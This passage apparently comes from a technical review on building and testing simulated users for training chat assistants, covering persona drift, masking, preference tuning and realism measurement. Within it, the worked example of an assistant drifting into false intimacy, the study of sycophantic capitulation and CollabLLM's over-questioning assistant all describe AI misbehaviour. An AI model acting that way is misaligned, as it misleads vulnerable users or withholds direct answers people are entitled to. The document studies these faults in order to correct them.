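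For echoing, this is the best-supported of the three causes, because the experiment changed only the labels. But the choice of model also matters. With the same standard history, GPT-4o-mini echoed in 57% to 82% of conversations when it played the user, while DeepSeek and Qwen did so in 9% to 41%.

Developers who already swap the role labels before each call may have most of the benefit, because the usual swap is the same operation with "assistant" in place of SELF and "user" in place of PARTNER. Luo and Laban's baseline appears to be a shared transcript without that swap, and they did not test their labels against a correctly swapped transcript.

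### Rewarding consistency

Relabelling leaves the simulator's weights alone. Abdulhai and colleagues instead trained the simulator to stay in character. They defined three measures, all based on a judge model J that returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they aren't:

prompt-to-line = (1/T) Σ_t J(P, r_t)

line-to-line = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{t≥2} min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)

Q&A = (1/(TK)) Σ_t Σ_k J(a_k, â_{t,k})

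P is the simulator's prompt, including the persona, and r_t is the simulated user's message at turn t, out of T messages. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of messages that fit the prompt. It would detect the nurse's request for longer answers but not her invented inventory. Line-to-line consistency compares each message with every earlier one and takes the minimum score, so a single conflict gives the message a 0. Q&A consistency compares a model's answers to K questions about the user based on the persona alone (a_k) with its answers based on the conversation up to each turn (â_{t,k}). It can detect a patient whose persona includes a fear of crowds but whose messages imply a love of parties.

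The judge agreed with human raters on 75% to 90% of prompt-to-line decisions, depending on the task. For Q&A consistency in open-ended conversation, agreement was 49.6%, no better than chance.

Any of the measures can serve as a reward for training the simulator, instead of the assistant, with reinforcement learning. Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way for three roles (a chat partner, a student and a mental health patient), using only the prompt-to-line measure. The patient role badly needed this training because simulated patients with depression tended to be "cured" after a few turns.

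The paper's abstract reports a cut in inconsistency of over 55%, while the results section gives gains in consistency of 58.5% for the chat partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. These are different quantities, since a rise in consistency from 0.62 to 0.98 is a gain of 58% but removes about 95% of the inconsistency. It is therefore unclear which result the 55% figure describes, though training clearly raised the score in all three roles. Consistency also stayed high in dialogues of up to 60 turns. However, the main test used the same measure as the reward, and people checked only ten dialogues.

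### Reminding the simulator

A developer who can't retrain the simulator can remind it of its persona during the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared when and how to do this in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on an 18-item questionnaire with a maximum score of 54.

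Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Scheduled reminders came after messages 8, 16 and 24. Triggered reminders came whenever the score had moved at least about 4.3 points from its first reading. The program showed each reminder to the simulator for one reply and kept it out of the transcript. The last column shows how much each method slowed the decline after message 8.

| Content of the reminder | Timing | Final score | Slower decline |
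|---|---|---|---|
| Full persona | Scheduled | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | Triggered | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two-sentence reminder to follow the persona | Scheduled | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder to follow the persona | Triggered | 10.6 | 27% |
| Instruction about specific behaviours | Triggered | 18.9 | 87% |

The timing of reminders made no reliable difference overall, even though the triggered conditions usually used more of them. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than a short reminder, but both wore off quickly. The score fell by about 5 points in intervals without a reminder, which include the steep early decline, and barely changed in intervals with one. A developer who wants a simple method could therefore repeat the full persona on a frequent schedule.

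Another model wrote the instruction about specific behaviours, using the persona, the last four messages and the items on which the student's score had changed. For example, the instruction might tell the student to lose track of the friend's question. The large advantage of this instruction suggests that, besides forgetting, simulators have trouble turning a general description into behaviour that suits the moment. But the study introduced the extra model, the recent context and the ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped.

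The 87% is also easy to overinterpret, because the same questionnaire items guided the corrections and scored the result. The target was the simulator's own early behaviour, whether or not that was realistic, and Leins and colleagues warn that "stability is not validity". A real student might mention being distracted in the first few minutes and then talk about a group project. If a simulated student did the same, the questionnaire would record a decline in symptoms and the correction would bring them back.

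### When the user should change

All of these measures count change in the simulated user as failure, but real people change their minds, and many talk to an assistant because they want help doing so. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified shifts in tone or perspective.

The formulas make this likely. Prompt-to-line consistency compares each message with the original prompt and leaves out the conversation between them. If the nurse distrusts long answers but comes to value one that got her deposit back, the judge cannot know she had a reason. Line-to-line consistency can be worse. Suppose she sends ten messages that each take a side on going to court. If a good argument changes her mind at message 5 and she keeps her new view, messages 5 to 10 all conflict with the first four, and she scores 3/9. If she switches sides at message 5 for no reason and switches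 back at message 6, message 5 conflicts with the first four and messages 6 to 10 conflict with message 5, so she again scores 3/9. Unless the judge makes an exception for an acknowledged change of mind, a considered decision gets the same score as a random lapse. Luo and Laban's drift score has a similar flaw, since a user who has learned a better way to cope with stress should answer that question differently.

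The assistant can't learn which replies are better from a simulated patient who recovers whenever the assistant says something kind, because every reply looks good, or from one who can never improve, because good and bad replies look equally useless. Consistency rewards fix the first problem but, if pushed far enough, create the second.

A change in the simulated user is justified if something in the conversation accounts for it; otherwise it is drift. The nurse might accept mediation because the assistant showed her that court fees would exceed the deposit. She should then remember having wanted to sue, and still be a tired nurse who writes short messages. The change should also be in proportion to its cause. One useful answer might persuade her to read the next long one, but it shouldn't turn her into someone who asks for nine-point plans.

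A reward could allow for this by comparing each message with an updated description of the user, such as the mental-state record in *Mind2Dialogue*, instead of the original persona. The developer would have to make sure the updates are realistic, because if a model recorded that a patient was instantly cured, the patient's later messages would match the record and look consistent.

A more direct check is to replay the turning point. The developer takes the history just before the nurse changes her mind, generates 20 continuations after the assistant's original reply, and generates 20 more after a reply that leaves out the court fees. If she accepts mediation in 15 of the first set but only 3 of the second, the argument about fees changed her mind. If the second number is 14, she was drifting towards agreement anyway. None of the studies above included such a test. Even a simulated user that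 passed it might give in to good arguments more often than people do, which can only be checked against records of real conversations.

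## Turning transcripts into training examples

Even when the simulated user stays in role, some of the assistant's replies may be bad. Unless the developer removes or marks the bad replies, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate them as much as the good ones.

### Which tokens count

The number that supervised fine-tuning tries to reduce is called the loss:

L = −Σ_j m_j log p(x_j | x_1, …, x_{j−1})

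Here x_j is the token at position j, p is the probability the model gives it, and m_j is the mask, which is 1 or 0. A token with a mask of 0 adds nothing to the loss, but it stays in the context the model learns to use when predicting later replies. Developers usually set the mask to 1 for the assistant's replies and 0 for the system prompt and the user's messages.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons for masking the prompt. Training on it wastes training signal, and it can make the model memorise prompts instead of learning to respond to them. With simulated users, an assistant trained on both sides of the dialogue would also learn to write like the simulator. Developers training a user model want that effect, so they reverse the mask. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, for example, applies the loss to the user's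 messages and to the token that ends each one.

Masking had little measured benefit in the one direct comparison available. In *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?*, Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini (2026) trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to play film characters, a masked version with loss only on the character's final turn and an unmasked version with loss on the entire text, including both speakers' biographies. Rare words from the character's biography appeared in the character's own lines in 2.7% of dialogues with the mask and 2.9% without it, compared with 42% for the model before fine-tuning. Masking slightly increased copying from the other speaker's biography, from 1.3% to 1.7%. Because the mask also covered the biographies and the character's earlier turns, the experiment can't isolate the effect of masking the other speaker's turns.

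Developers also have to decide which of the assistant's replies count toward the training loss. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of one language model. The version that answers directly is trained on every assistant reply. The version that reasons first is trained only on the final reply and its reasoning, and the developers make up to five examples from each conversation, each with a different reply as the target. *One-Pass to Reason* (2025) explains that reasoning models are hard to train on every reply at once because they discard their reasoning after each one, so the history at turn 10 lacks the reasoning that the model had to produce at turn 9.

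The choice between computing loss on every reply and on one target reply per example matters more in long dialogues. In a conversation of 40 exchanges with 400-token replies, loss on every reply covers 16,000 tokens. Five examples with one target each cover 2,000 tokens, from at most five of the 40 replies. A developer who uses these five examples and wants the assistant to keep its character late in a conversation would have to include some late replies among the targets.

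### When the assistant has drifted

In the earlier example of the lonely man who has moved to a new city, the assistant might handle the first 25 turns well. But when he asks for a promise at turn 26, it might write, "I'll always be here, and nobody understands you as I do," and keep up this tone until turn 40.

The loss does not distinguish good replies from bad ones. If the developer trains on the whole transcript, 15 of the 40 replies teach the assistant to make such promises late in a conversation with a lonely person, which is the situation where the developer wanted it to keep behaving well. The developer can deal with this in several ways.

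| Remedy | What goes into training | What the assistant can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the transcript | Nothing | Nothing, and 25 good replies are lost |
| Cut it before the drift | Turns 1–25 | How to talk to him until he asks for the promise |
| Rewrite the bad reply | Turns 1–25, his request, and a new reply | How to decline the promise kindly |
| Pair the bad reply with a better one | The history up to his request, with both replies | To prefer the better reply to the one it actually wrote |

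Dropping dialogues in which the assistant drifts, or cutting them where the drift starts, takes little effort but removes the hardest moments. Suppose the assistant has a 3% chance of starting to drift at each turn. About 30% of 40-turn dialogues would then reach the end intact (0.97^40). Dropping the rest would leave conversations in which the simulated user was probably easier to handle. Cutting them would keep nearly every example from turn 1 but only about 30% of those from turn 40.

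A rewritten reply fills that gap. It might be, "I can't promise that, because I'm an AI and I don't know that I'll always be here. I can hear how much you wanted a yes." But turns 27 to 40 no longer fit, since the man thanks the assistant for its promise in his next message. The developer has to end the transcript at the new reply or restart the generation loop from there.

Pairing uses the bad reply as evidence of what to avoid. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, the loss for one pair is:

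L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺|h) / π₀(y⁺|h)) − log (π(y⁻|h) / π₀(y⁻|h)) ] )

Here h is the shared history, y⁺ is the better reply and y⁻ is the worse one. The model in training is π, and π₀ is a copy from before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. The loss falls when y⁺ gains probability relative to y⁻. The two replies should differ mainly in the promise, because the model learns from any consistent difference between better and worse replies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, notes that preference data often promotes overly long responses.

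Another remedy, used by researchers who train software agents, is to keep the mistake in the history but mask it. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) does this so that the model learns the correction without learning the error. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports a gain of over 2 points from masking erroneous steps in bug-fixing transcripts. For the lonely man, masking would help only if the assistant later took back its promise, because otherwise the transcript would contain no recovery to learn from. Mistakes like this one are also harder to find. *SWE-Lego* searches for error messages from the terminal, but a slide into false intimacy produces none, so a person or a judge model has to decide where it began.

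### Holding earlier replies constant

Masking a bad reply still leaves it in the model's context, where the model may imitate it. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) deal with this by writing the assistant's earlier replies themselves. They wanted to stop small models from giving in to users who push back.

The dataset contains 500 conversations with five user messages each, split into training, validation and test sets. In one, the user assumes the common cold is a single virus and keeps returning to that assumption after being told otherwise. Each training conversation becomes five examples, one ending at each user message. The assistant's earlier replies are short stubs, such as "I understand your concern. Let me clarify", followed by an answer. That answer stays the same throughout the history because "a history that flips would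 model the behavior we are training away."

The model then writes 64 responses to the last message, each with an answer and a prediction of how people will answer. The reward comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for getting honest survey answers when nobody can check them. Its main part is:

information score = log(share of responses giving this answer / predicted share)

Suppose all 64 responses include a prediction that 60% will answer "false", and 75% do. Each "false" then scores log(0.75/0.60) = 0.22, and each "true" scores log(0.25/0.40) = −0.47. Answers therefore score higher when they are more common than predicted. A second part of the reward scores the predictions for accuracy, and neither part requires an answer key.

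After training, all five models tested held their position longer, by an average of 0.18 to 1.04 turns out of five, and the gain was statistically significant for three. In a separate test with single questions, one model changed 4% of its answers under pressure, down from 23% before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples did slightly better on that test with about one-eightieth of the computation.

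The constant histories are a sensible precaution, but Mytsyk and colleagues did not compare them with histories in which the answer changes. The constant histories also complicate the claim that training needs no labels, because the stubs in the conversations about false assumptions contain the correct option. At turns 2 to 5, the model can therefore be right by copying its earlier answer. In the debate conversations, the stub's answer is arbitrary, and any repeated answer counts as a success in the test. The training may thus teach consistency more than judgement, the same weakness as in Pressure-Tune's dialogues.

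An assistant trained only on histories in which it holds steady also gets no practice at recovering after it has given in. Software-agent researchers keep mistakes in the history for that reason. No one has compared the two approaches for training an assistant's character. A developer could reasonably use both, with steady histories in most examples and some examples in which the assistant notices an earlier lapse and corrects it.

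### User turns written in advance

The users in that study follow a fixed list of messages. A message like "I still disagree. Are you sure about your answer?" fits almost any reply, so the researchers could write it before the model answered. Using fixed messages saves the cost of running a simulator and gives every model the same user turns. If a developer rewrites one of the assistant's replies, the later user messages may still fit.

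The drawback, as with any fixed script, is that the user can't react. *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises tests with prewritten messages for "unnatural, shallow conversations". Live simulation avoids this if the simulator's reactions are believable. *PersonaForge* (2026) applies live simulation to agents that use software tools. Its simulated users write short messages, add information gradually and sometimes correct the agent.

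In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) built conversations from user turns written in advance. They started with single requests, mostly from real users, and had GPT-4.1 write other user messages to go before each one. Some were paraphrases of the request, to represent a dissatisfied user trying again, and others were related questions, to represent someone exploring a subject. GPT-4.1 wrote each message from the original request alone, without seeing the other messages or any reply. The researchers then combined the messages into conversations of 2 to 8 user turns, with the original request last, and had GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 32B write the assistant's replies.

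They also made self-talk conversations, in which a model played the user and, unlike the users in the stacked conversations, could react to the assistant. It amended its instructions, asked for clarification or built on what the assistant had just written.

The researchers' benchmark gives a model a conversation of up to eight user turns and compares its last reply with its reply to the same request asked alone. A judge model, GPT-4.1, picks the better one. A score of 50% on this self-comparison means the earlier turns made no difference overall, and a lower score means they made the replies worse. A second score compares the last reply with GPT-4's answer to the single request. The table also gives results on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and MMLU, a test of knowledge.

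| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Self-comparison | Against GPT-4 | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before the experiment | 30.1 | 10.0 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| + 10,000 stacked conversations | 42.9 | 24.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| + 10,000 stacked and self-talk | 41.9 | 20.7 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| + 20,000 stacked and self-talk | 42.7 | 22.2 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
| Preference tuning without multi-turn data | 35.0 | 37.4 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
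| + 10,000 stacked conversations | 41.2 | 39.1 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| + 10,000 stacked and self-talk | 40.9 | 38.7 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| + 20,000 stacked and self-talk | 44.2 | 43.4 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Fine-tuning on the stacked conversations raised the self-comparison score by 12.8 points but lowered IFEval by 4.6 points and MMLU by 5.3. Preference tuning raised the self-comparison score by up to 9.2 points with almost no such losses. Graf and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning depends more than preference tuning on the quality of the model that writes the replies, and they recommend either preference tuning or a strong generator. All the self-comparison scores remain below 50%, so the trained models still did worse at the end of a conversation than on a fresh request.

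Much of the fine-tuning gain remained when the training conversations had only one turn. Training on the mixed set of 10,000 conversations, each cut to a single turn, still raised the self-comparison score from 30.1 to 40.2, about 86% of the gain from the full conversations. The extra turns mattered more in the comparison with GPT-4, where the single-turn version achieved about 64% of the gain. Cutting the conversations to two turns gave 43.5 on the self-comparison, slightly better than the full length. The single-turn version lost as much as the full version on IFEval and more on MMLU, so the multi-turn format doesn't seem to have caused those losses.

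The results are weak evidence about whether reactive users are worth the effort. Graf and colleagues never trained on self-talk alone. The mixture scored a point lower than the same number of stacked conversations after fine-tuning and 0.3 points lower after preference tuning, but each result comes from a single run, and differences that small could be due to chance.

The test's user messages are also synthetic and, like the training data, are self-contained requests on related topics. A model can therefore do well by answering the last message and ignoring the rest. The test measures whether earlier turns distract the model, but not whether it can combine details given over several turns or keep its character under pressure. The conversations are also not especially long. *PersonaForge* analysed real sessions of people using coding and computer agents, and found that about three-quarters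 had more than one user turn, with a median of ten user turns among those.

### What developers disclose

*Olmo 3* describes the use of simulated conversations in an assistant's training in unusual detail. Its preference data includes 5,000 prompts from self-talk and 5,000 labelled "synthetic context", while its list of fine-tuning data shows none from either source. This is consistent with the *TURNWISE* results, in which preference tuning avoided the losses. Graf and colleagues, several of whom work at the same institute, write that open training recipes consist mainly of single-turn data and that developers add multi-turn data without systematically studying what it contributes.

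A report can describe one part of the process in detail and omit another. *Mellum2 Technical Report* specifies which replies count toward the loss, but that doesn't show whether a person or a simulator wrote the user's messages, because the masking rule is the same either way. Maiya and colleagues noted that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose their full methods for training character. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes testing the model with 850 simulated users, which leaves open whether similar users helped to train it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much simulated conversations contribute to a commercial assistant's steadiness or its lapses.

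### Giving an early reply credit for what follows

Reinforcement learning needs new rollouts throughout training, partly because most methods compare the current model's probability of writing a reply with its probability at the time the reply was written. These methods can't use transcripts from another model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls reusing such transcripts a trap.

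Scoring each rollout as a whole can reward bad turns along with good ones. If the lonely man finally phones his sister, a high score for the conversation also rewards the promise at turn 26. *ROSS* (2026) describes the same problem in maths and coding, where rewarding a successful attempt can reinforce mistakes made along the way.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score each reply by what tends to happen after it. They pause the conversation at a reply, simulate several continuations, score each resulting conversation and average the scores:

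MR(m_j) = average of R(t_1…t_j, f) over simulated futures f

Here m_j is the reply at turn j, t_1…t_j is the conversation up to and including that reply, and f is one possible continuation. The score R is task success plus a judge's rating of how well the assistant engaged the user, minus a penalty for the amount of text. The window is the maximum number of further turns to simulate.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A provides code at once, but the code does things the user didn't ask for, such as removing common words. Reply B asks which tokeniser the user wants and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers A. A test of the code gives both replies zero, since A's code is wrong and B has none yet. Scoring over a window of two or three turns gives B a much higher score, because the simulated user answers B's questions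 and the assistant then writes correct code.

Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user and trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways. In the table, document similarity measures how close the finished text is to a target article, and engagement is a judge's rating on the document task. All scores are out of 100.

| Version | Document similarity | Code passing tests | Maths accuracy | Engagement |
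|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 |
| DPO on stored conversations | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82 |
| DPO with live simulation added | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 |

Most of the improvement in task scores came from training on stored conversations. Those conversations also depended on the simulator, which had helped rank the replies, but the developer could generate them once instead of throughout training.

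GPT-4o-mini simulated the user in both training and these tests, so the table can't show whether the assistant learned to work with people or only with the simulator. A study with 201 people is better evidence that training with a simulator can help real users. Participants wrote documents with one of three assistants over at least eight turns, and those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original. Ratings of the original model declined between turns 6 and 9, while ratings of the trained model rose.

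The assistant also learned to ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it did so in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given. A simulated user who answers every question without getting annoyed does little to discourage unnecessary ones, although Wu and colleagues did not test whether this caused the problem.

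For a stable character, the main difficulty is the length of the window. Wu and colleagues found that two turns balanced benefit and cost well. If the assistant promises the lonely man that it will always be there, he is delighted for the next two turns, and a judge of engagement would probably give the conversation a high score. If it declines, he calls it cold. He doesn't cut off his sister until turn 32, six turns after the promise and outside the window, so the reward could favour the wrong reply.

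A longer window would catch the harm but require more simulation. Comparing four possible replies at each of 40 turns, with three continuations of two exchanges each, takes 960 simulated exchanges for one dialogue, and a window of eight exchanges would take 3,840. With the longer window, the reward would also depend on eight turns of the simulator's predictions about how a lonely man behaves. In fine-tuning, an unrealistic user supplies a misleading history, but here the user's reactions also affect which replies the assistant learns. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tests how much the choice of simulator matters by training assistants against different ones.

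## Measuring and improving the realism of simulated users

The realism gap is the measured difference between how simulated users and real ones behave. A simulator can have a small gap on one measure and a large one on another.

### Three levels of realism

A message is realistic if a person could have written it in that situation. A conversation is realistic if the messages also follow from one another as a person's would, so that the user remembers what happened, reacts to mistakes and stops at a plausible point. A population of simulated users is realistic if it varies as real people do, with similar proportions who are rude, get confused or leave after two messages.

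Simulated users can be realistic in their individual messages, in whole conversations and as a population, and realism at one level doesn't guarantee it at the others. Suppose a simulated user opens with "landlord kept my deposit what do i do", then thanks the assistant for every reply, including one that cites another country's law, and carries on until the turn limit. Most readers would find the opening message convincing, but not the whole conversation. If the developer fixed that problem and all 1,000 simulated users then typed in lower case and objected at the same point, each conversation would look fine on its own, but the population would be unrealistic. A program that answered every turn with a random message copied from real chats would produce genuine messages in the right overall mix, but the conversations would make no sense.

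A simulator can match real users on average and still misrepresent how they vary. If half of real users stop after 2 messages and half after 12, the average is 7. A simulator whose users all stop after 7 messages matches that average, but none of its conversations has a realistic length.

### Customer service with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the same customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench. In this test, an AI agent handles requests for an airline or an online shop, looks up records and follows company policy, while a language model normally plays the customer. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people covered all the tasks, which also showed how much one group of people differs from another.

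The simulated customers were more polite than people and wrote longer messages. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulators also volunteered information early. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a person would typically just ask for help with a return.

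When an interaction went badly, people sometimes wrote things like "This is ridiculous". Simulators tended to politely try another approach, and GPT-4o changed strategy in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. Zhou and colleagues used word lists to count these reactions across all turns, not only those after a mistake, so the figures don't show that the agent's errors caused the reactions.

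The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. A developer relying on that simulator would underestimate how often the agent fails with people.

To compare simulators overall, the researchers scored each behaviour with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the simulator's rate and H is the rate for people, so equal rates score 100. GPT-4o scores 48 on polite turns and 7 on short ones. The table averages such scores within four kinds of behaviour. Outcome error is the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, averaged over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. The User-Sim Index combines all of these with a score for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

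| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Outcome error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 0.140 | 62.0 |

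DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest index of all 31 simulators but was still well short of the human score. The separate columns are also useful because a simulator can do well on one measure and badly on another. GPT-4o's style was among the least human, yet its outcome error was close to the difference between two groups of people. GPT-4o may therefore be good enough for estimating how often an agent completes a task, but not for training an assistant's character, which depends on how the assistant answers a curt or angry message.

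The index captures little of the variety among users, because it uses one average per behaviour. It would give the same score if every simulated customer were polite in 15% of turns or if a few were always polite and most never were. The human baseline is also imperfect, because the participants were role-playing from written instructions. Someone with no real flight to lose may be more patient than a stranded passenger, or quicker to give up.

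Zhou and colleagues also compared how people and GPT-5.1 judged the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human than people did, by 55% of the rating scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the task was done. τ-bench's automatic score, which checks the final state of the database, differed from people's judgments even more. Participants rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that it scored as failures. Some may have missed errors because customers can't see the database, but the disagreement is still a reason not to use either the automatic score or human judgments alone as a reward.

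Making simulated users more realistic by changing the prompt is hard. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini a persona prompt based on their own findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the outcome error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. They describe this as a small first attempt that doesn't rule out better prompts.

### Choosing between assistants

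An imperfect simulator might be good enough for a developer who only wants to know which of several assistants people would prefer. *SimulatorArena* tests this idea with 909 conversations between 107 crowd workers and nine assistants. The workers either got help with a maths problem or wrote a document, then rated the assistant.

In the maths conversations, people wrote about 16 words per message, while GPT-4o, prompted to play them, wrote 88. Adding a target range for message length brought GPT-4o's messages down to 21 words. Adding a profile of the particular person, including how they ask for clarification and give feedback, also made the simulated conversations better at ranking assistants. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing.

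These correlations are encouraging, but they only measure how well the simulator ranks the assistants. A simulator that rated every assistant two points too high would have the same correlations. The profiles also came from the conversations the simulator was meant to reproduce. GPT-4o read each transcript to find out how the person wrote and, for some versions, which concepts they struggled with. A developer who invents new users has no such transcripts, so the results with invented profiles would probably be worse.

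The same data show how much real users vary. In 12 of 34 pairs of people who worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, one person reached the right answer and the other didn't. A simulator that always plays a typical student would miss that variation, even if its messages sounded natural.

### Comparing whole populations

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) built RealSim, a framework for comparing the distributions of behaviour in real and simulated conversations. They selected about 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, from travel planning to mental health, each with at least four turns on one task. They summarised each task in one line and had seven simulators pursue it with GPT-4o mini as the assistant. They compared the real and simulated conversations on eight features: the purpose of each message, feedback, emotion, personal information,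 knowledge, length, vocabulary and errors.

For features with categories, they used total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

Here p_k and q_k are the shares of real and simulated cases in category k. If 90% of real messages gave no feedback and 10% gave praise, and the simulated messages were split evenly between the two, the distance would be 0.40, or 40 on the scale in the table. A lower distance is better. A "generic" simulator was told only that it was a human user, and an "informed" one received a persona suited to the task.

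| Users | Words per conversation | Turns | Purpose | Feedback | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | 7.0 | – | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic | 418 | 7.0 | 28.3 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, informed | 524 | 6.3 | 29.6 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 5.0 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, informed | 2,102 | 7.0 | 14.9 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

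The prompted simulators wrote far more than people and gave much more praise. Adding a persona barely changed their feedback or the purpose of their messages, but it made them reveal much more about their supposed lives. A detailed persona can therefore make a simulated user less realistic, because the simulator tends to mention everything in it. A real person with diabetes may ask what to have for breakfast without mentioning when they were diagnosed or who cooks.

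A simulator can match the average length of real conversations and still miss how length varies by domain. Conversations from the generic GPT-4o mini simulator had the same average number of turns as the real ones, but across the 16 domains, the correlation between real and simulated turn counts was only 0.18, compared with 0.66 for UserLM.

UserLM came closest to people on most features. Liu and colleagues expected the test to favour it because it was trained on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that also supplied part of the test's real data. UserLM wrote only about 12 words per turn, while people wrote 21, possibly because a recommended setting rejected any message longer than 25 words. Its vocabulary was also much less varied than people's.

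The real users in the comparison had talked to earlier assistants, so some of the difference in behaviour could be a response to the assistants' different replies.

### Training a model to write the user's side

Naous and colleagues trained UserLM to write the user's side of real conversations. They removed near-duplicates from WildChat, which left 384,336 English conversations. GPT-4o read each one and summarised what the user wanted without giving the details. A conversation with three user messages then became four training examples. In the first, the model is given only the intent and learns to write the opening message. In the next two, it is given the intent and the conversation so far and learns to write the second and third messages. In the last, it is given the whole conversation and learns to output the token that ends it. The researchers kept each person's conversations in a single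 part of the data, so the model was tested on users it had not seen in training.

They first measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ_i log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) )

N is the number of tokens in the text, and P is the probability the model gave to token x_i given the tokens before it. If a message had three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, their product would be 0.01 and the perplexity would be 0.01^(−1/3), or about 4.6. On average, the model would be as uncertain as if it were choosing between 4.6 equally likely tokens at each step.

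UserLM had a perplexity of 7.42 on PRISM, the collection of chats it had not trained on, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 13% for each token a person wrote. Llama 3 8B Instruct, an assistant of the same size, had a perplexity of 36.29, or about 3% per token.

Perplexity mainly measures how well the model predicts single messages. At each step the model reads the real conversation up to that point, so the score doesn't reflect how its own earlier messages can cause errors in a simulation. When the model is given an intent, its score also benefits because GPT-4o wrote that summary after reading the messages the model has to predict.

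Naous and colleagues therefore added tests of what the model writes itself:

| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the conversation when the person did (F1) | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Keeping the user's role (%) | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the intent (%) | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |
| Sounding human to an AI detector (%) | 0.04 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
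| Variety of opening messages (%) | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |

In the role test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The simulator fails if it gives an answer. In the intent test, the assistant suggests changing the subject, and the simulator should keep to its original question. GPT-4o often answered the question or accepted the new subject.

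UserLM's advantage over the two GPT models is large on every row, but some rows measure realism better than others. The rows for keeping the role and the intent have no human scores for comparison, and real people sometimes guess an answer or get distracted, so 100% may not be the right target. The detector, Pangram, looks for AI-written text. As Naous and colleagues point out, most such text comes from assistants, so a high score mainly shows that UserLM doesn't write like an assistant. The detector's scores also cover only opening messages.

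### When a harder user is only a worse one

Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o act as the assistant and solve 65 small maths and programming tasks in conversation. It scored 74.6% when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. They conclude that realistic users expose weaknesses that cooperative simulators do not.

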